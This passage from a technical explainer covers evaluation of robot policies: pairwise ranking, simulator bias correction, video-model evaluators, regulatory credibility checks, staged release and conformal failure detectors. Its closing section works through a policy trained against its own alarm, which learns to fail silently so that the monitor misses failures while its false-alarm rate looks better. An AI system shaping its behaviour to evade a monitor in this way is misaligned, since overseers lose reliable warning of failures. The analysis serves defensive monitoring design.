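$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

A policy whose ability is 1 higher than another's is expected to win 73% of comparisons between them. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty and for how well each policy suits different groups of tasks, because a task that both policies fail gives little evidence about which is better.

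For RoboArena, evaluators made 612 blind comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the comparisons was closer to the full results than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, and it was already good after about 100 comparisons. But the full results came from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, which probably favoured RoboArena.

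Because the scenes vary so freely, the method is poorly suited to measuring the effect of changing only the camera angle or one object. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests for that. They also haven't tested how well the system withstands evaluators who deliberately give false ratings.

*RoboColosseum* uses a similar method on a larger scale, with paid operators and 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. It assigns more comparisons to pairs of policies whose relative strength is still uncertain. Choosing pairs this way reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing them at random took roughly 1,000.

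Policy rankings depended heavily on the robot. In a separate test, with every policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task, rankings on different robots agreed only weakly (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). A highly ranked policy can still be unreliable. In the open comparisons, MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score of the five vision-language-action models in every task category, but it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks in each.

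### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and physical trials are accurate but few. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them in a method called SureSim. The team runs the policy in some scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and uses these pairs to estimate the simulator's bias. It then corrects the average from a much larger set of simulations:

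$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

Here $Y_i$ is the real result in paired scene $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated result in the same scene, and $f_j$ is the result of an additional simulation. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired simulations in the first average, which uses the data more efficiently.

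Suppose a cart is tested in the same 60 scenes in simulation and on the physical machine. The simulated cart docks in 54 (90%) and the physical cart in 45 (75%), so the simulation overstates the docking rate by 15 points. If the simulated cart docks in 92% of 2,000 additional runs, subtracting those 15 points gives an estimate of 77% for the physical cart.

The correction removes the bias whatever the simulator's quality, but it reduces the uncertainty only if the simulator predicts which scenes are hard. For the formula above, the variance of the estimate is

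$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

With enough simulations, the second term almost disappears. Physical trials alone would give $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$, so the simulator helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$. If real and simulated results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-f) = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2,$$

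and the correlation has to be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen objects. They measured how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They tested 60 objects both physically and in simulation, with five physical runs each, and ran up to 700 additional simulations. The correlation between physical and simulated results was 0.72. SureSim reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, and needed over 25% fewer hardware trials than physical testing alone to reach the same precision. For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim needed over 20% fewer trials.

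With the hardest starting position for π0 left out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim did no better than physical trials alone. The policy succeeded more consistently on the robot, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. Running more simulations doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of paired runs.

For the same reason, SureSim can't rule out a rare failure that the simulator never shows. If every $f$ for that failure is zero, then $Y-f$ is just $Y$, and 60 physical runs without the failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 5%.

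### Testing policies inside a video model

A team can use a video model instead of building a simulated copy of each scene. The model predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The policy responds to the predicted images, and a person or another model judges the resulting video.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 for a two-armed robot. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

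They measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages the results:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \left|R_i - R_j\right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the model puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\right].$$

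Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real trials, and the model predicts 50%, 55% and 20%. Only the top two are in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.10, so the result is $(0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 \approx 0.07$. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore adds only a small penalty.

The team also used an image editor to add new objects, distracting toys and different backgrounds to the scenes. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble. The videos showed why, with the robot going for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. In other edited scenes, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both dangerous behaviours on the real robot with props, so a video model can find failures that a team wouldn't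 want to look for on hardware.

Papers on later evaluators report very close agreement with physical results. *ProWorld* (2026) also tests two other models on the same 12 combinations of policy and task. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* test policies from RoboArena. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real performance.

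| Evaluator | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy in differently edited scenes | 0.86 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | The same 12 combinations | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | The same 12 combinations | 0.33 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies in 90 matched sessions | 0.983 |
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* | Eight policies and the RoboArena leaderboard | 0.989 |

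These figures are less conclusive than they look. With only six policies, a correlation of 0.983 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.85 to 0.998. That study also gave the video model each policy's full sequence of actions, so it didn't test how the policies would react to the generated images.

A high correlation can also coexist with a large bias. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s predictions is

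$$\text{predicted} = 0.82 \times \text{real} + 10.5,$$

in percentage points. A policy that never succeeds would get a predicted success rate of about 10%. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, it would have been about 18%. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes the same kind of error in its baseline model, which generated successful endings after failed grasps. That test used simulated outcomes as the reference instead of a physical robot.

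*WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether video models reproduce the type and stage of each failure, including on a physical humanoid that sweeps up trash and collects clothes. Which model was most accurate depended on the task and on what the test measured. One model's error in the stage of failure was about twice as large for sweeping as for collecting clothes. A team that wants to use a video model to look for wrong goals should therefore check it against physical failures in the same task.

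### What an outside assessor asks for

Engineers who know their simulator's weaknesses can allow for them, but an outside assessor needs evidence that the simulation is credible. In the European Union, Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Under it, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its *virtual toolchain* (the models, software and data behind the results) is credible.

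The regulation names five properties to assess. Capability concerns what the toolchain can model and the risks of relying on it. Accuracy is how well it reproduces measured data, and correctness is whether its data and algorithms are sound. Usability covers the training and experience users need. Fitness for purpose is whether the toolchain suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

A warehouse cart falls outside this regulation, but its makers could expect similar questions.

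| Question | Evidence for the cart |
|---|---|
| Can someone reproduce the result? | Stored versions of the simulator, its settings and the policy |
| Is the result free of numerical error? | The same stopping distance after halving the time step |
| Which inputs matter most? | Results with friction, delay and sensor noise varied separately |
| Does it match the physical machine? | Stopping distances from floors that engineers didn't use to fit the model |
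| How uncertain is it, and what margin covers that? | A range for the friction value, with extra braking distance |

The match has to cover the conditions for which the manufacturer uses the simulator, including wet floors. An assessor should also ask which scenes the manufacturer simulated and whether the lamp and the dock were apart in any of them.

The case for approval includes physical tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, as well as simulation. United Nations guidelines for assessing automated driving take the same approach, combining simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit and monitoring of vehicles in use. These guidelines preceded work on a UN regulation for automated driving systems.

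### Releasing the machine in stages

Some failures are too rare for even a careful test programme to measure their rate in advance. A staged release limits the damage while the team collects more evidence. RoboArena does this on a small scale. Before a new policy goes to the other institutions, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a few test scenes, ready to step in if it is about to damage the robot.

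The cart might begin in a closed aisle at low speed, with a person holding a stop button. After 300 clean trips, it could move to one working warehouse with someone on call, and after 3,000 more, to other sites. The team should decide beforehand which events would send the cart back a stage. Conditions change at each stage, so a clean record in the closed aisle is only weak evidence of how the cart will behave in a busy warehouse. A retrained policy should repeat the early stages, because the earlier trips tested a different policy. At every stage, the team should keep logging whether the battery charged, as they did in simulation.

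### Setting an alarm

A *run-time failure detector* monitors the policy as it runs and produces a score that should rise when something is going wrong. The score might come from the policy's internal activity or from disagreement between predictions. Engineers must choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. They can use *conformal prediction* to set it from past runs, and many detectors need only successful ones.

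Suppose the engineers have 19 successful runs that played no part in building the detector. They note the highest score in each run, sort the 19 values, and use the 18th smallest as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same pool, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among all the runs. It exceeds the threshold only in one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $2/20 = 10\%$. In general, for $n$ runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value in position

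$$k = \left\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This works for any score, however poor.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this use of each run's highest score as simple but conservative. A robot's score may normally rise when it touches an object, and a constant threshold has to allow for that peak throughout the run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore uses a threshold that changes over time. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formula

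$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, $\sigma_t$ describes their usual spread, and $\hat{q}$ comes from ranking the runs by their largest deviation. If $\hat{q}$ is 2, an average of 0.20 and a spread of 0.05 while the arm is reaching give a threshold of 0.30. During contact, an average of 0.50 and a spread of 0.10 give 0.70. A score of 0.45 while reaching would now set off the alarm, although a constant threshold of 0.70 would miss it.

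The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs but doesn't ensure that the detector catches any failures. A detector that always gives the same score satisfies the guarantee because its score never exceeds the threshold, but it catches no failures. Engineers also need recorded failures to measure how many the detector catches and how early.

False alarms can also overwhelm the people who respond to them. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and 1% fail. A detector that catches 80% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, produces 80 real alarms and 990 false ones. Lowering the permitted false-alarm rate to 1% requires at least 99 calibration runs and a higher alarm threshold, and the detector will usually miss more failures as a result.

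The calculation also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this is only approximately true for tasks that weren't in the calibration data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings can break the guarantee, so engineers need to recalibrate during long use.

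### Training a policy against its own alarm

If the policy is penalised in training for setting off the detector's alarm, it changes in response, and the old calibration runs no longer represent it. Wan and colleagues conclude that the detector's guarantee holds for a frozen policy and weakens for one trained against the detector. They add that SureSim's correction would also need recalculating after retraining, because the paired runs came from the old policy.

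The damage may not show up as false alarms. Suppose 80% of a policy's runs succeed, and the detector raises an alarm in 10% of the successful runs and 80% of the failures. Training, at a temperature of 0.5, deducts 1 point for each alarm and gives no other reward. By the formula for the drawer policies, this multiplies the share of runs with an alarm by $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ before rescaling.

| Outcome | Share before | Share after |
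|---|---|---|
| Success, no alarm | 72% | 90.9% |
| Success, false alarm | 8% | 1.4% |
| Failure, alarm | 16% | 2.7% |
| Failure, no alarm | 4% | 5.0% |

The policy fails less often than before, and the detector raises fewer false alarms. But the detector now catches only 35% of failures, and silent failures have become more common. Anyone who checked only the false-alarm rate would think the detector had improved.

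Retraining can also push false alarms above their limit, for example if the new policy succeeds with faster movements that the detector finds unfamiliar. Some methods widen the safety margin to allow for such changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an amount proportional to the largest change in the policy:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|_\infty.$$

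If the old margin around a person is 0.5 metres, the policy changes by at most 0.05 and $\beta$ is 4 metres, the new margin is 0.7 metres. This calculation requires a reliable value for $\beta$, which limits how much a change in the policy can affect what happens around the robot. For a neural network that controls a robot from camera images, that value may be hard to establish or too large to be useful.

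A simpler precaution is to keep the alarm detector out of the reward. After each policy update, engineers can freeze the policy, collect new successful runs to reset the threshold, and measure the detection rate again on new failures.
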